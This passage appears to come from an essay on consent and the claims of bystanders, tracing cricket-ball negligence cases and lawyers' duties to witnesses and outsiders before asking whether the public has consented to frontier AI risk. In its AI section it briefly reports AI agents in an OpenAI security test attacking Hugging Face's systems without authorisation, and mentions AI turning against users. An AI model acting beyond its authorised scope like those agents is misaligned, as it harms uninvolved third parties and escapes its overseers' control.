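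Lord Reid, in a passage quoted in the High Court's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), said that even the most careful person can't avoid "creating some risks and accepting others". This resembles Fletcher's idea of background risks that everybody shares. But Reid thought the case was close to the borderline and said he would have decided it differently if the risk had been more than extremely small. He also warned other clubs not to assume they were safe just because nobody had been hurt yet. According to *Six and out?* (2003), a history of the case, no other cricket club had by then escaped liability in such circumstances in any reported case.

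In the Court of Appeal's *Miller and Another v. Jackson and Others* (1977), balls from a village cricket ground kept landing in the garden of a couple who had a house on a new development beside it. *Miller v Jackson* records that Mrs Miller could not use the garden during matches and often left the house. The club had paid for the property damage, and nobody had been hurt. The trial judge awarded the couple £174.14 in damages, including £150 for the inconvenience, according to Cricket Country's *Miller vs Jackson*. He also granted an injunction that would have stopped the cricket.

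Two of the three appeal judges held the club liable in both negligence and nuisance. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane contrasted *Bolton*, where a single freak hit had caused the injury, with a series of incidents that were certain to happen again. He added that moving to a nuisance doesn't bar a person from complaining about it, so the club couldn't argue that the Millers had accepted the cricket by buying a house beside the ground.

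The judges split differently on the injunction. Lord Justice Cumming-Bruce agreed that the club was liable but thought it would be unfair to stop cricket on such an old ground, since the village would lose out and Mrs Miller herself enjoyed living next to an open space. Lord Denning put the public interest in cricket above the couple's private interest. Estates Gazette reports that these two judges discharged the injunction, with Lane dissenting. The Open University also reports that it was discharged, but the judge in *Lewis* later wrote that the court had upheld it.

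So the Millers could claim damages but could not stop the game. Their position resembles that of the dock owner in *Vincent*, who had to let the ship stay but could make its owner pay for the damage.

Phoebe Lewis, the claimant in the 2020 case, was walking through Battersea Park on an August evening in 2014 when she heard a shout. She looked up and a cricket ball hit her in the left eye. The path ran only a few metres outside the boundary. A county court judge awarded her £16,911.84, mainly because the council had not put up a sign warning that a match was being played with a hard ball.

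Mr Justice Stewart reversed this decision. He asked whether the path was reasonably safe, and thought the first judge should have taken account of the park's history. People had played cricket next to the path since at least 1897, and the pitches had 317 bookings in 2014 alone. The park received at least ten million visits a year. The parks officer, who had worked for the council since 1989, knew of no similar injury from a stray ball elsewhere in the borough. Stewart accepted that this didn't prove none had happened, but concluded that the chance of an accident was remote. As for the sign, he reasoned that anyone on the path could see grown men playing cricket and would assume they were using a proper ball.

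### Care and waiver

Castle and the Millers won, while Stone and Lewis lost. If going near a game waived claims for its ordinary accidents, all four would have lost, most clearly the Millers, who had chosen to live nearby. The outcomes depended instead on how often the balls came and whether the people in charge should have done more about them.

*Lewis* fits less neatly than *Bolton* because Stewart relied partly on how obvious the cricket was, which could look like assumption of risk. But he used that point to answer the complaint about the missing sign. He called the path reasonably safe because an accident was unlikely, and an accident was just as unlikely for a tourist who had never heard of cricket.

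The reason a claimant loses matters even if she gets no money either way. If Stone had waived her claim, the club could have let more balls into the road without wronging her, at least within the terms of the waiver. But she lost only because the risk was too small, so she kept her claim in full. If the club had lowered its fence and balls had started landing in the road every Saturday, she would probably have won the next case.

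*Sutton* is the main counter-example, because the judges held that a man looking for his lunch had assumed a risk. Their phrase about "bystanders", read broadly, could cover anyone near a game, but they had already noted that Sutton came to the tournament to watch. If he had been crossing the park on his way home, most of their reasons would not have applied. The ruling extends the risk he accepted as a spectator to his whole visit, including the time when he wasn't watching.

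This still extends assumption of risk quite far. Sutton had come to watch his son, and he stood where he did because his son's team had put its shade tent there. On Strudler's account he assumed the risk only if it was fair to impose it on him, and the tent could easily have been pitched somewhere safer. The California Court of Appeal's test would be whether moving the tent could have reduced the danger without altering soccer, and it plainly could have. The boy who kicked the ball has a better defence, because the New York judges doubted whether a young player's misdirected kick was even arguably negligent.

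They also said that spectators don't consent to reckless or intentional acts. If the boy had aimed at Sutton for fun, he could not have used the hours Sutton had spent at the tournament as a defence. In these cases, choosing to attend counts as a kind of entering, but it exposes a person only to accidents. None of the people outside the grounds lost a claim merely because they were nearby.

### What the rulings can show about morality

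The judges in these cases disagreed about much, including whether Miss Stone should get anything and whether cricket should continue next to the Millers. Clubs had every reason to argue that their neighbours had accepted the game, and *volenti* was a familiar defence. The argument failed against the Millers and decided none of the other outsiders' claims, which is some evidence that it is a bad one. Even Lord Denning, the judge most sympathetic to the club, appealed to the public interest when he let the cricket continue. But the evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because judges follow one another. The English judge in *Lewis* worked from *Bolton*, and the New York judge in 1933 was looking at *Castle*.

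Some of the judges' reasons are good reasons for a court but have little to do with whether one person wronged another. George objected to the consent approach partly because it would make cases harder to resolve without a trial. That doesn't show that Knight had no complaint when Jewett ignored what she had just asked him.

Appeal courts also decide narrow questions. In *Bolton*, Lord Porter asked whether the trial judge's view of the risk was unwarranted, not whether it was the best view, and Lord Normand called the issue finely balanced. None of these cases involved a player who meant to hit an outsider, so they are good evidence about stray balls but only indirectly support the much firmer judgement that a boxer may not punch a passer-by.

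Negligence law mainly decides who pays damages, and someone can owe an apology, a hospital visit or a higher fence without owing damages. Lord Radcliffe recognised this in *Bolton*. He was sure that a reasonable man would have kept playing cricket behind the same fence, but he declined to say whether such a man would think it proper, after an accident, to offer his victim nothing except the thought that "a social being is not immune from social risk".

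## People drawn into court cases, and people a case endangers

The batsman whose ball hit Bessie Stone did not mean to hurt anybody, but an advocate who makes a truthful witness look like a liar has usually planned it. The witness may be there only because a court ordered her to come.

Few people in a courtroom can simply leave. A claimant has chosen to sue and can drop the case. The person she sues can stay at home but will probably lose. A criminal defendant has no choice, and a witness who ignores a summons may go to prison for contempt. The complainant, the alleged victim of the crime, may have called the police herself, but the prosecutor decides whether there will be a trial and can summon her even if she changes her mind. She called the police for protection, and in doing so she did not agree to be called a liar in court.

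On the consent account, almost nobody in court except a claimant has waived any rights. Lawyers who defend partisan advocacy therefore have to justify it on other grounds, and they disagree about which.

### Keeping the client's secrets

In *Professional Responsibility of the Criminal Defense Lawyer* (1966), the American law professor Monroe Freedman argued that a lawyer may discredit a witness he knows to be truthful, let a client testify when he knows the client will lie, and give legal advice that could tempt the client to lie. Several judges, including the future Chief Justice Warren Burger, tried to have Freedman disbarred for the lecture that became the article. Freedman recalls in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* (2008) that the charges failed after four months of hearings and deliberations.

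His example for the first question is a man wrongly accused of a robbery, who admits to his lawyer that he was a block away five minutes before it happened, walking in the other direction. At the trial, one witness mistakenly identifies him as the robber. Then an elderly woman, nervous and wearing glasses, testifies that she saw him a block away at five to eleven. She is right, but her evidence makes the mistaken witness more believable. The lawyer may be able to save his innocent client by making her seem confused and short-sighted.

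Freedman's argument for doing so runs roughly like this:

1. A lawyer can't defend someone properly without knowing all the facts.
2. Clients, especially poor ones who didn't choose their lawyer, will reveal all the facts only if the lawyer won't use them against them.
3. A lawyer who goes easy on a witness because of something the client told him is using it against the client.
4. So he must question the witness as hard as he would have if the client had told him nothing.

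Suppose 100 defendants go to trial, and 40 of them have told their lawyers they are guilty. If lawyers questioned witnesses gently in those 40 cases and harshly in the other 60, jurors who noticed the pattern could treat gentle questions as a confession. Defendants would notice too, and would stop telling their lawyers anything awkward. The innocent man who was a block away would then keep quiet about it, and his lawyer would be unprepared for the woman with the glasses.

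This is a strong argument about what a lawyer owes his client, but it doesn't show that the elderly woman has lost any claim against him. If humiliating her wrongs her, the client can't permit it, and neither can a rule that clients find useful.

Freedman could answer that the client also has rights, which count against the witness's. Freedman (1998), in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, ties partisan advocacy to the United States Constitution, which gives an accused person the right to a lawyer and to confront the witnesses against him. He therefore relies on the defendant's right to a defence in place of the witness's consent. That right plainly covers questions about the witness's eyesight, but his critics dispute whether it covers leaving a jury with a belief that the lawyer knows to be false.

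The legal profession accepted Freedman's view that a defense lawyer may discredit a truthful witness, but rejected his view on perjury. As Stephen Gillers describes that view, a lawyer who has tried and failed to withdraw from the case should present the client's false testimony in the usual way. The American Bar Association's rules forbid this. Yet a jury may reach the same wrong verdict by disbelieving a truthful witness as by believing a lying defendant.

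One explanation is that the two questions involve different people. According to Woolley, a question in legal ethics is hard either because a lawyer's professional duties conflict with one another or because they conflict with the lawyer's personal morality. Perjury creates a conflict between two professional duties, one to the client and one to the court. Lawyers owe very few professional duties to the woman with the glasses, so discrediting her mostly conflicts with their personal morality.

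### Being a friend to the client

In his 1976 essay "The Lawyer as Friend", the Harvard law professor Charles Fried (not the Fried who criticised contractualists on accidents) asked whether a good lawyer can be a good person. A lawyer spends a great deal of effort on one client, who may be neither the neediest nor the most deserving person the lawyer could help.

Fried thought a lawyer's partiality to a client was no worse than partiality to a friend. In a tribute to him, Kennedy (2025) quotes his remark that "we are entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" and to give it where we like. Fried called the lawyer a "special purpose" friend, who takes on the client's interests in dealings with the law. Critics soon pointed out that friends don't usually charge for their help.

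The lawyer's bill is the smaller difficulty with comparing lawyers to friends. Friendship answers what Applbaum calls the problem of restricted reasons fairly well, because it explains why someone may spend his Saturday helping one person rather than another who needs him more. It does little to answer the problem of permissible violation. A man who helps a friend move house may not smash the landlord's windows to get the deposit back, and loyalty would not excuse him.

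Fried saw this, and separated the wrongs a lawyer commits in person from the harms the law causes through him. On his view, if a debtor escapes a just debt because his creditor sued too late, the time limit is at fault, but if the debtor's lawyer lies to the creditor, the lawyer is at fault. A badly drawn law therefore takes the place of the victim's consent when the law causes the harm, but nothing takes its place when the lawyer commits the wrong himself. The distinction is sensible, but cross-examination is hard to place on either side of it, because the law allows the question and the lawyer chooses whether to ask it and in what tone of voice.

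### The adversary system excuse

The philosopher David Luban named the usual defence of such conduct the "adversary system excuse". A reviewer of his book *Legal Ethics and Human Dignity* defines it as the claim that an advocate's role protects him from moral responsibility for the larger effects of what he does for clients. Luban accepts that roles can matter, and his earlier book *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) sets out four conditions for a good excuse of this kind. The role's duties must require the act, the role must need those duties, the institution must need the role, and the institution must be good. An institution that is only slightly better than the alternatives can't excuse much.

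Luban (2009), in *The adversary system excuse*, first published in 1983, argues that the American adversary system is only slightly better than the alternatives, if at all. Its defenders claim that two partisans are more likely than one investigator to uncover the truth. Nobody can reliably check this, because in most disputed cases nobody knows the truth apart from what the trial established. Scientists don't ordinarily investigate a question by appointing two people to hide whatever hurts their own side. The system also doesn't simply give everyone their legal rights, because each lawyer tries to get the client as much as the law can be made to yield, including things the client has no right to. In Germany judges do much of the questioning, and Germans do not seem to have fewer rights as a result.

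Luban concludes that the best case for the adversary system is practical, since it works about as well as the alternatives and would be expensive to replace. That is a good enough reason to keep the system, but a weak reason to ruin an honest person's reputation.

Luban makes an exception for criminal defence. The state has the police, the prisons and far more money than most defendants, and a society may reasonably want to make it hard for the state to lock people up, even if some guilty people go free. In criminal cases, he therefore justifies the lawyer's role by the need for protection from the state instead of by consent. In a dispute between two companies, or two drivers, he thinks the excuse mostly fails and lawyers should answer to ordinary morality.

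Applbaum also argues that even a well-designed system may not justify what people do within it. "Invisible hands don't violate people", he writes, "people violate people." Legislators may be right to allow a kind of conduct, because a ban would do more harm than good, even though it is wrong for anybody to engage in it. Free speech laws, for example, allow people to be cruel to their mothers. An advocate who defends his conduct by appealing to the overall balance that partisans produce gives legislators a reason to allow it, but doesn't show that he is right to engage in it.

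### The authority of law

The legal ethicist W. Bradley Wendel thinks this kind of criticism gives the lawyer's own moral opinions too much weight. In *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010), he argues that people disagree about justice, often in good faith, and that the law lets them live together anyway. It does so by settling what each may do and claim, through procedures that treat them as equals. A lawyer who refuses to assert a client's legal right because she considers it unjust is replacing that settlement with her own view of justice.

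This applies the authorisation account to courtrooms. A decision by a public to which the witness belongs takes the place of her consent. This position is stronger than Fried's in one way, because the permission comes from something with authority over the witness as well as the lawyer.

Wendel's position also has limits that Freedman's lacks. Wendel thinks lawyers should help clients get what they are legally entitled to, which may be much less than what they want. He harshly criticizes the government lawyers who stretched the law on torture after 2001, because a lawyer who pretends that the law permits something is not deferring to a public decision. He also accepts that a lawyer who acted rightly in her role may still have reason to feel she has harmed someone.

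The weak point is the same one that Estlund's theory of authority reveals in the case of the town council's licence. A legitimate court can give a witness a duty to appear and answer questions, but it doesn't follow that she has lost her claim against the person asking them.

### Cross-examining Grace

Suppose a man robs a woman named Grace outside a railway station and admits it to his lawyer. Grace correctly identifies him in court. At the time of the robbery, the nearest street lamp was broken and she wasn't wearing her glasses. She was treated for depression some years ago, and she sometimes gambles.

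The lawyer could ask her about the lamp and the glasses. He could suggest that she lost the money on a horse and invented the robbery. Or he could ask about the depression because she will probably cry and the jury may think her unstable, rather than because it affected her eyesight.

The consent account allows the questions about the lamp, though Grace never agreed to them. Like the manufacturer who lost a sale to Zach, she has a complaint only if she had a claim to begin with, and people have no claim against others mentioning the street lighting. But Grace does have a claim against being falsely accused of fraud, and she hasn't waived it, so on this account the story about the horse wrongs her. The questions about depression also wrong her if their only use is to hurt her.

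Freedman would ask whether the lawyer would have used these tactics if the client had not confessed. If so, he would say that the confession makes no difference and that the lawyer would be wrong to hold back. His first question covered attacks on a witness's credibility as well as her reliability, so his argument seems to cover the tactic involving the horse too, at least if the lawyer has some evidence of her gambling.

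On Fried's view, the accusation seems to be a wrong that the lawyer personally commits. A friend who made the same accusation to Grace's employer would be slandering her.

Luban's exception for criminal defence gives reasons both for and against the questions about the lamp. They make the state prove its case against the defendant, but Grace is also a single person, summoned by the state, and she needs protection at least as much as the defendant does. In *Lawyers and Justice* Luban argued along these lines against discrediting a rape complainant by bringing up her sexual past. His later book bases the value of legal practice on human dignity, and according to its reviewer he thinks that lawyers affirm dignity by helping people tell their stories. Grace has a story too, but she has no lawyer of her own, since the prosecutor represents the public.

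Wendel would look at the law, which varies. American judges generally don't let a lawyer make a damaging suggestion without a good-faith basis, so he can't make up the horse. The English Bar's code of conduct goes further. When a client has confessed, the barrister may test whether the evidence proves the charge, but may not suggest to witnesses that the client didn't do it. English defendants still get a defence under this rule, so it is hard to argue that a defence requires more.

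Appealing to the law helps Grace less when the law is bad. Until the 1970s, American defence lawyers could often question a rape complainant about her other sexual partners to discredit her. Legislatures then restricted the practice. On Wendel's account, the complainants of the 1960s had a good complaint against the law but a much weaker one against the lawyers who used it, a view most of them would probably have found unconvincing.

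American practice remains closer to Freedman's view than to the English rule. In *United States v. Wade* (1967), Justice Byron White observed that a defence lawyer will normally try to confuse a witness if he can, "even a truthful one". The American Bar Association's standards for criminal justice likewise let defence lawyers cross-examine witnesses they know to be truthful, but tell prosecutors not to discredit such witnesses. This difference fits Luban's reason, protection from the state, better than Fried's or any general theory of contests. A theory of contests would lead us to expect the same rules for both sides.

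The permission to test a truthful witness seems sound. Grace would want the same protection if somebody wrongly accused her, so she has her own reason to accept questions about lamps and glasses. The case for permitting accusations of fraud against her is much weaker, because the courts could forbid them without depriving innocent defendants of much, just as the boxing promoters could move their platform.

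### An aneurysm

In August 1956 two cars collided in Minnesota. David Spaulding, who was 20, was a passenger in John Zimmerman's car. The crash crushed Spaulding's chest and broke several bones. His father sued on his behalf because Minnesota law treated people under 21 as minors.

The defence had its own doctor examine David. The doctor reported an aneurysm of the aorta, a swelling in the body's main artery, which might burst and kill him. The doctor couldn't be certain whether the accident had caused it. David's own doctors hadn't noticed it. His lawyer could have asked for the report but didn't, and the defence lawyers didn't tell him about the aneurysm. In March 1957 the two sides settled for $6,500. Because David was a minor, a judge had to approve the settlement, and did so without hearing about the aneurysm.

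Two years later David needed a check-up for the army reserve. His family doctor found the aneurysm, and surgeons quickly operated. David, now an adult, asked the court to reopen the case. The trial judge set the settlement aside, and in *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962) the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld his decision.

The court's reasoning protected David less than the result did. The trial judge accepted that the defence lawyers had acted in good faith and that no rule required them to reveal what they knew while the two sides were negotiating. But once the sides had agreed and went together to ask for the court's approval, they were no longer adversaries in the ordinary sense, and the defence should have been frank with the court. If David had been 21, the settlement would not have needed approval and, assuming he survived, he would presumably have had to keep to it.

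As the opposing party, David was the person in the lawsuit most like the other boxer. His father had chosen to sue, and perhaps anyone who sues accepts that the other side will bargain hard and won't volunteer the weaknesses in its case. Accepting that is very different from accepting that the other side will let David die. Likewise, a boxer who sees his opponent choking on a gumshield may not just stand by.

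The excuses look weak here too. This was a civil case about money, so Luban's reason for zeal in criminal cases doesn't apply. Loyalty to the client isn't much of a reason either, unless the client wanted the secret kept. Roger Cramton and Lori Knowles, who studied the case's history in the 1990s, reported that the lawyers apparently never asked the young drivers whether they did. Clients can waive confidentiality, and Zimmerman might well have done so to save his passenger's life.

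### Two graves

Robert Garrow stabbed a young camper to death in New York's Adirondack Mountains in July 1973, and the police caught him after a long manhunt. The court appointed Frank Armani to defend him, and Armani brought in Francis Belge. Garrow told them he had killed other people, including two young women who were still missing, Susan Petz and Alicia Hauck. He told them where the bodies were. The lawyers found and photographed Petz's body in an old mine shaft and Hauck's in a Syracuse cemetery, but said nothing.

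Petz's father came to ask whether the lawyers knew anything about his daughter, and they didn't tell him. They hinted to the prosecutor that they could help with unsolved cases if he would accept an insanity plea, but he refused. Other people came across the bodies that winter. At the trial in the village of Lake Pleasant in June 1974, Garrow described the killings himself in support of his insanity defence, and the lawyers then admitted what they had known. The jury convicted him.

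The public was furious, and a grand jury indicted Belge under health laws that require a decent burial and a report of certain deaths. The judge dismissed the charges, giving more weight to Garrow's constitutional right not to incriminate himself than to those laws. The appeal court agreed with the result but added that a lawyer must also observe "basic human standards of decency". It did not say what those standards would have required Belge to do.

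Freedman's argument is strongest in this case. The lawyers knew where the women's bodies were only because Garrow trusted them, and the bodies were evidence that could convict him of murder. If they had told the parents, later clients like him would have told their lawyers nothing. The women were already dead, so telling the parents would not have saved anyone.

The parents' position is still harder to answer than Grace's. They weren't witnesses, and they hadn't come near the case except to ask for help. They wanted to know whether their daughters were alive. In the lawyers' defense, Garrow had caused the parents' suffering and they had only failed to end it. That distinction supports the lawyers' silence better than their offer to the prosecutor, which used the parents' ignorance to bargain.

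Garrow escaped from prison in 1978, and Armani's name was on a list of people he seemed to be hunting. This time Armani told the police that Garrow had described hiding in the undergrowth near where he was last seen and waiting for the search to move on. The police found Garrow near the prison and shot him.

### Whom the Model Rules protect

The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states adopt with changes, now draw a line similar to Armani's. Rule 1.6 makes nearly everything a lawyer learns about a client's case confidential, with listed exceptions. Under Rule 1.6(b)(1), a lawyer may reveal as much as he reasonably believes necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm".

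That wording dates from 2002. The earlier version covered only crimes that the client was going to commit, so it would not have let the lawyers in *Spaulding* mention an aneurysm. The official comment on the present rule gives an example involving outsiders. If a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply, the lawyer may tell the authorities if this is necessary to stop people falling gravely ill.

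| Rule | Whom it protects | From what | Does it override the client's secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | The court | False statements, and evidence that the lawyer knows to be false | Yes, and the lawyer must speak if nothing else will put it right |
| 1.6(b)(1) | Anyone | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm | The lawyer may speak, but doesn't have to |
| 4.1 | Opponents and anyone else he deals with | False statements of material fact, and silence that would assist a client's crime or fraud | A duty to break silence applies only where Rule 1.6 allows disclosure |
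| 4.4(a) | Opponents, witnesses and outsiders | Tactics with no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden, and illegal ways of getting evidence | No |

A lawyer can be required to reveal a client's secrets only to protect the court. The exception is understandable, since a trial is useless if the judge can't rely on what the lawyers tell her. But a lawyer who discovers that a witness he called lied about a date may have to tell the judge, while one who discovers that his opponent is about to die can choose whether to tell anyone.

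Rule 4.4(a) forbids only tactics with no substantial purpose beyond embarrassing or burdening Grace, and making her cry in front of the jury has another purpose if it helps to win. The rule therefore protects her less against cruelty that helps the lawyer's case than against pointless cruelty, which competent lawyers seldom use.

*Spaulding* would still be a difficult case. The defence lawyers could now warn David about his aneurysm, but they would break no rule by staying silent. Silence is not a false statement, and Rule 4.1 wouldn't require them to speak unless their silence assisted a fraud. Any judge who had to approve the settlement would still expect them to be candid. In the Lake Pleasant case, the rules would still require silence because nobody was in danger.

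### Does distance help?

In boxing and cricket a person's protection mostly increased with her distance from the game, and someone might expect the same pattern in court.

The distinction between participants and outsiders holds for what lawyers do to people on purpose. A lawyer may demand an opponent's private letters and question him for a whole day, but may question a witness only about matters the judge considers relevant. He cannot force a passer-by to answer questions about her depression, and if he broke into her flat to look for evidence, he would be committing a crime as well as breaking Rule 4.4(a). *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers* points to many other doctrines that limit zeal to protect non-clients or the public, and asks whether these limits are part of a lawyer's loyalty from the start or restrict it from outside.

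When lawyers keep information to themselves, people further from the case can be worse off. David Spaulding had a lawyer who could have asked for the medical report. Grace has a prosecutor who can object and a judge who can stop the questions. Petz's parents had nobody in the case to act for them and no right to demand an answer. The people who drink the water in the polluted town don't know there is anything to ask about. Someone in the courtroom can at least see the other side's lawyer and know to be wary of him.

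The rules make up for this only when the harm is death or serious injury, with narrower exceptions for some frauds in which the client has used the lawyer's services. They didn't cover Alton Logan's wrongful imprisonment. He was convicted of murdering a security guard in Chicago in 1982. Two public defenders, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, knew he hadn't done it because their client, Andrew Wilson, had told them he was the killer. They wrote a statement, signed it and locked it in a metal box. They later said they would have come forward if the jury had sentenced Logan to death, but it gave him life, and he spent 26 years in prison.

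He was drawn into his own trial as a party, but he was an outsider to Wilson's. No account of advocacy that relies on the rights of the accused has an easy answer for him, because he was an accused person too. Massachusetts has since extended its version of the rule, so a lawyer there may break confidentiality to prevent someone's wrongful execution or imprisonment.

Freedman's argument suggests that the exception would do little for people like Logan. A client who knew about it might not confess, and his lawyers would have nothing to reveal. But that would leave the innocent prisoner no worse off than he is with lawyers who know and stay silent, and some clients will confess anyway. The exception could hurt clients, though, who may get a poorer defence because they dare not be frank.

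Strict secrecy did help Logan in one way, though, because it led Wilson to trust his lawyers, and they persuaded him to let them open the box after his death. Wilson died in 2007, and Logan was released from prison the following year.

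## Whether any of these permissions reaches the public exposed to frontier AI

The people who build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, have been much more open than Andrew Wilson's lawyers, who kept their secret for 26 years. Several of them have said publicly that their work could end in a catastrophe, and most of the people it would kill have nothing to do with the work. Warning the public is better than staying silent, but it doesn't give developers permission to go ahead.

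### Who has entered

OpenAI competes with Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and others for customers, researchers and money. The founders and investors chose to compete, and ordinary market permissions cover what they do to one another. Anthropic may cut its prices or hire away OpenAI's best researcher, and an investor who loses everything because a rival's product was better has no grounds for complaint.

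The staff also chose to take part, know more about the dangers than almost anyone, and can leave. The Indian Express article *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 because he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent. If he is right, resigning did not make him safer. A colleague who stays may have accepted the danger for herself, but she can't accept it for her children or neighbours.

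Some people are closer to drawn-in parties, such as writers who had never heard of the companies that trained AI systems on their work. Others live beside the data centres. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building more data centres, and that even more oppose building them nearby. A town council can weigh the noise and water bills against the tax revenue, much as the council in the boxing example weighed the promoters' licence. But it has no say over what a company trains inside the building, and a disaster caused by the resulting system would also affect people outside the town.

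Nearly everybody else is an outsider, apart from people who use the products and might count as participants.

In July 2026, AI agents harmed an outsider during a security test that OpenAI was running. The agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people and had no part in the test. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* calls the attack an unauthorised cyberattack.

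Security testing relies on permission, as boxing does. Breaking into a computer is normally a crime, but a company that sets up a machine for testers to attack has agreed to attacks on that machine. Hugging Face had given no such permission. The fact that it works in the AI industry doesn't excuse OpenAI, just as a boxer may not punch another professional boxer who is sitting in the audience.

Nobody at OpenAI aimed at Hugging Face, so the case is closer to the cricket ball than to the deliberate punch, and the natural question is whether OpenAI took enough care. Lord Reid warned other cricket clubs not to feel safe just because nobody had been hurt yet. After July, AI companies can't say that nobody has been hurt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports a warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within six to twelve months more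 powerful agents behaving in this way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that damage would fall on people much further from the industry than Hugging Face.

### What the developers say about the danger

In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, Amodei said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10 and 25 per cent. That category is broader than extinction, so he was not estimating the same risk as the researcher who resigned.

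Anthropic's own assessment sounds much milder. The Indian Express reported that in August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk that its models would go badly wrong from "very low" to "low". That rating concerns Anthropic's current models, while the researcher was considering the next ten years, so it doesn't contradict the larger figures.

These numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed many civilisations building such systems and so the risk can't be calculated from past cases, as the accident rate for cars can. People who are paid to build AI may overestimate or underestimate the risk. Critics have accused Amodei of exaggerating the danger as a kind of advertising. The Indian Express also notes that when Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in a 2023 letter, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter dwelt on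 hypothetical future threats and ignored present misuse.

If the critics who doubt the danger are right, the public has much less to complain about. But developers who think their systems may be dangerous can't use the critics' view as a defence, just as a man who thinks a gun may be loaded can't justify pulling the trigger because other people believe it is empty.

The researcher's estimate of a 10 per cent chance over a decade is about 1 per cent a year. In One Store, the example of a city that keeps its gas in a single tank, the yearly chance of an explosion that killed everyone in the city was one in a million, and even that was hard to justify. His estimate is about 10,000 times higher. Even if he has overstated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be ten times what the city faced, and it would fall on the whole world.

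Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it, so it is wrong to picture AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon, for instance, depends on the safeguards its developers chose and how they tested them.

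He is surely right about this, but it makes the developers' position harder to defend. If they couldn't reduce the danger, they would have to justify only the decision to build. Because they can, they also have to justify any danger they could have removed but didn't. The boxing promoters were in the same position with their platform.

Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, made a similar point about cars when writing about Google DeepMind's discussion of AI that turns against its users. In the April 2025 passage, which Willison quotes on his blog, Clark imagines Ford announcing that it can't rule out that its cars might start running over crowds of people, and calling this a long-term research challenge. People on the roads put up with one another's ordinary driving, but nobody thinks that this covers a car that chooses whom to run over.

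### Who the developers think gave them permission

In 2016, according to The New Atlantis, Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. His reason, quoted in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, was that if he weren't involved, he would be asking why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI has never held the election. Truthdig's writer complains that the companies released their systems "without our permission or consent".

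The companies don't really deny that the public hasn't given permission. In *Why Anthropic's CEO spends so much time warning of AI's potential dangers*, an interview for the American television programme 60 Minutes, Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, and Amodei answered, "Honestly, no one." According to a summary by OpenAI, its chief futurist, Josh Achiam, told an audience early in 2026 that AI safety needs democratic input to define acceptable risk. If so, someone should have obtained that input before taking the risk.

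Altman has defended the release of ChatGPT as a public service. In a 2023 profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he said that OpenAI could have worked in private for five more years, but that the public would then have had no time to prepare. This seems a good reason to release a product, and people can't consent to risks they don't know about. But Strudler's trespasser could read the sign and stay off the land, while the public has no similar way to avoid the risks of frontier AI.

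### Whether using a chatbot is consent

Some defenders of the companies say the public has already consented by using their products. Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, about a tenth of the world's population. Even if that number has since doubled, four in five people are not weekly users, and the argument doesn't apply to them. Using the products could at best give the companies permission to endanger their customers, but the systems that worry people endanger others too.

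Most customers' consent is not valid either. To be valid, it would have to be voluntary, informed, and cover the act in question.

Many people use chatbots voluntarily, but others use them because an employer insists or because they fear falling behind colleagues who do. In a contribution published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, one expert complains that AI is spreading through institutions without giving individuals much information or agency. A clerk whose firm has built an AI system into its email has about as much choice about using it as Sherwood's manager, who can't refuse to negotiate, has about negotiating.

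To be informed, a user would have to know roughly what might go wrong and how likely it is, and the people who build the systems disagree about this. The terms of service don't help much. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* describes a hypothetical digital copy of a person that gives interviews and endorses products, supposedly permitted by a clause in the terms she clicked through. If that is poor consent, clicking through is even weaker consent to something the terms don't mention.

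A more basic difficulty is the scope of consent. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has agreed to let a company process the question. The company also intends to build a successor that may be smarter than any human, but it doesn't need that successor to supply the recipe, because the existing model can already do so. Similarly, Strudler's passenger had agreed to a ride from Marcello, who could have driven her while sober.

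A boxer can escape further punches by retiring between rounds, but a ChatGPT user who deletes her account faces the same chance of an AI catastrophe as before. Her neighbour who never opened an account faces the same chance, so it is hard to see how opening one could have exposed the user to it.

A better argument concerns subscribers, because their payments help to fund the next model. A subscriber who complains about the danger may sound hypocritical, perhaps a little like a spectator who buys a season ticket to boxing and then objects to the sport. But she has not given up her claim by subscribing, and she had no power to give up anyone else's.

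Users themselves seem to distinguish the AI products they use from the wider project of developing AI. The Pulse of NH reports that in an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 50 per cent of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 57 per cent said it was bad for society. These figures add up to 107, so at least 7 per cent must have given both answers. Mariah Arlt, a 33-year-old from Missouri, may be one of them. She appears in a Czech news report on the poll, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. AI tools helped her understand a legal dispute about housing that she could hardly manage alone, but AI-made videos have deceived her, and she doesn't want her two children to use AI as a substitute for real contact with people.

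### What a poll can't do

Pollsters have asked the public about AI so often that one might hope to learn directly from the answers whether people consent or refuse.

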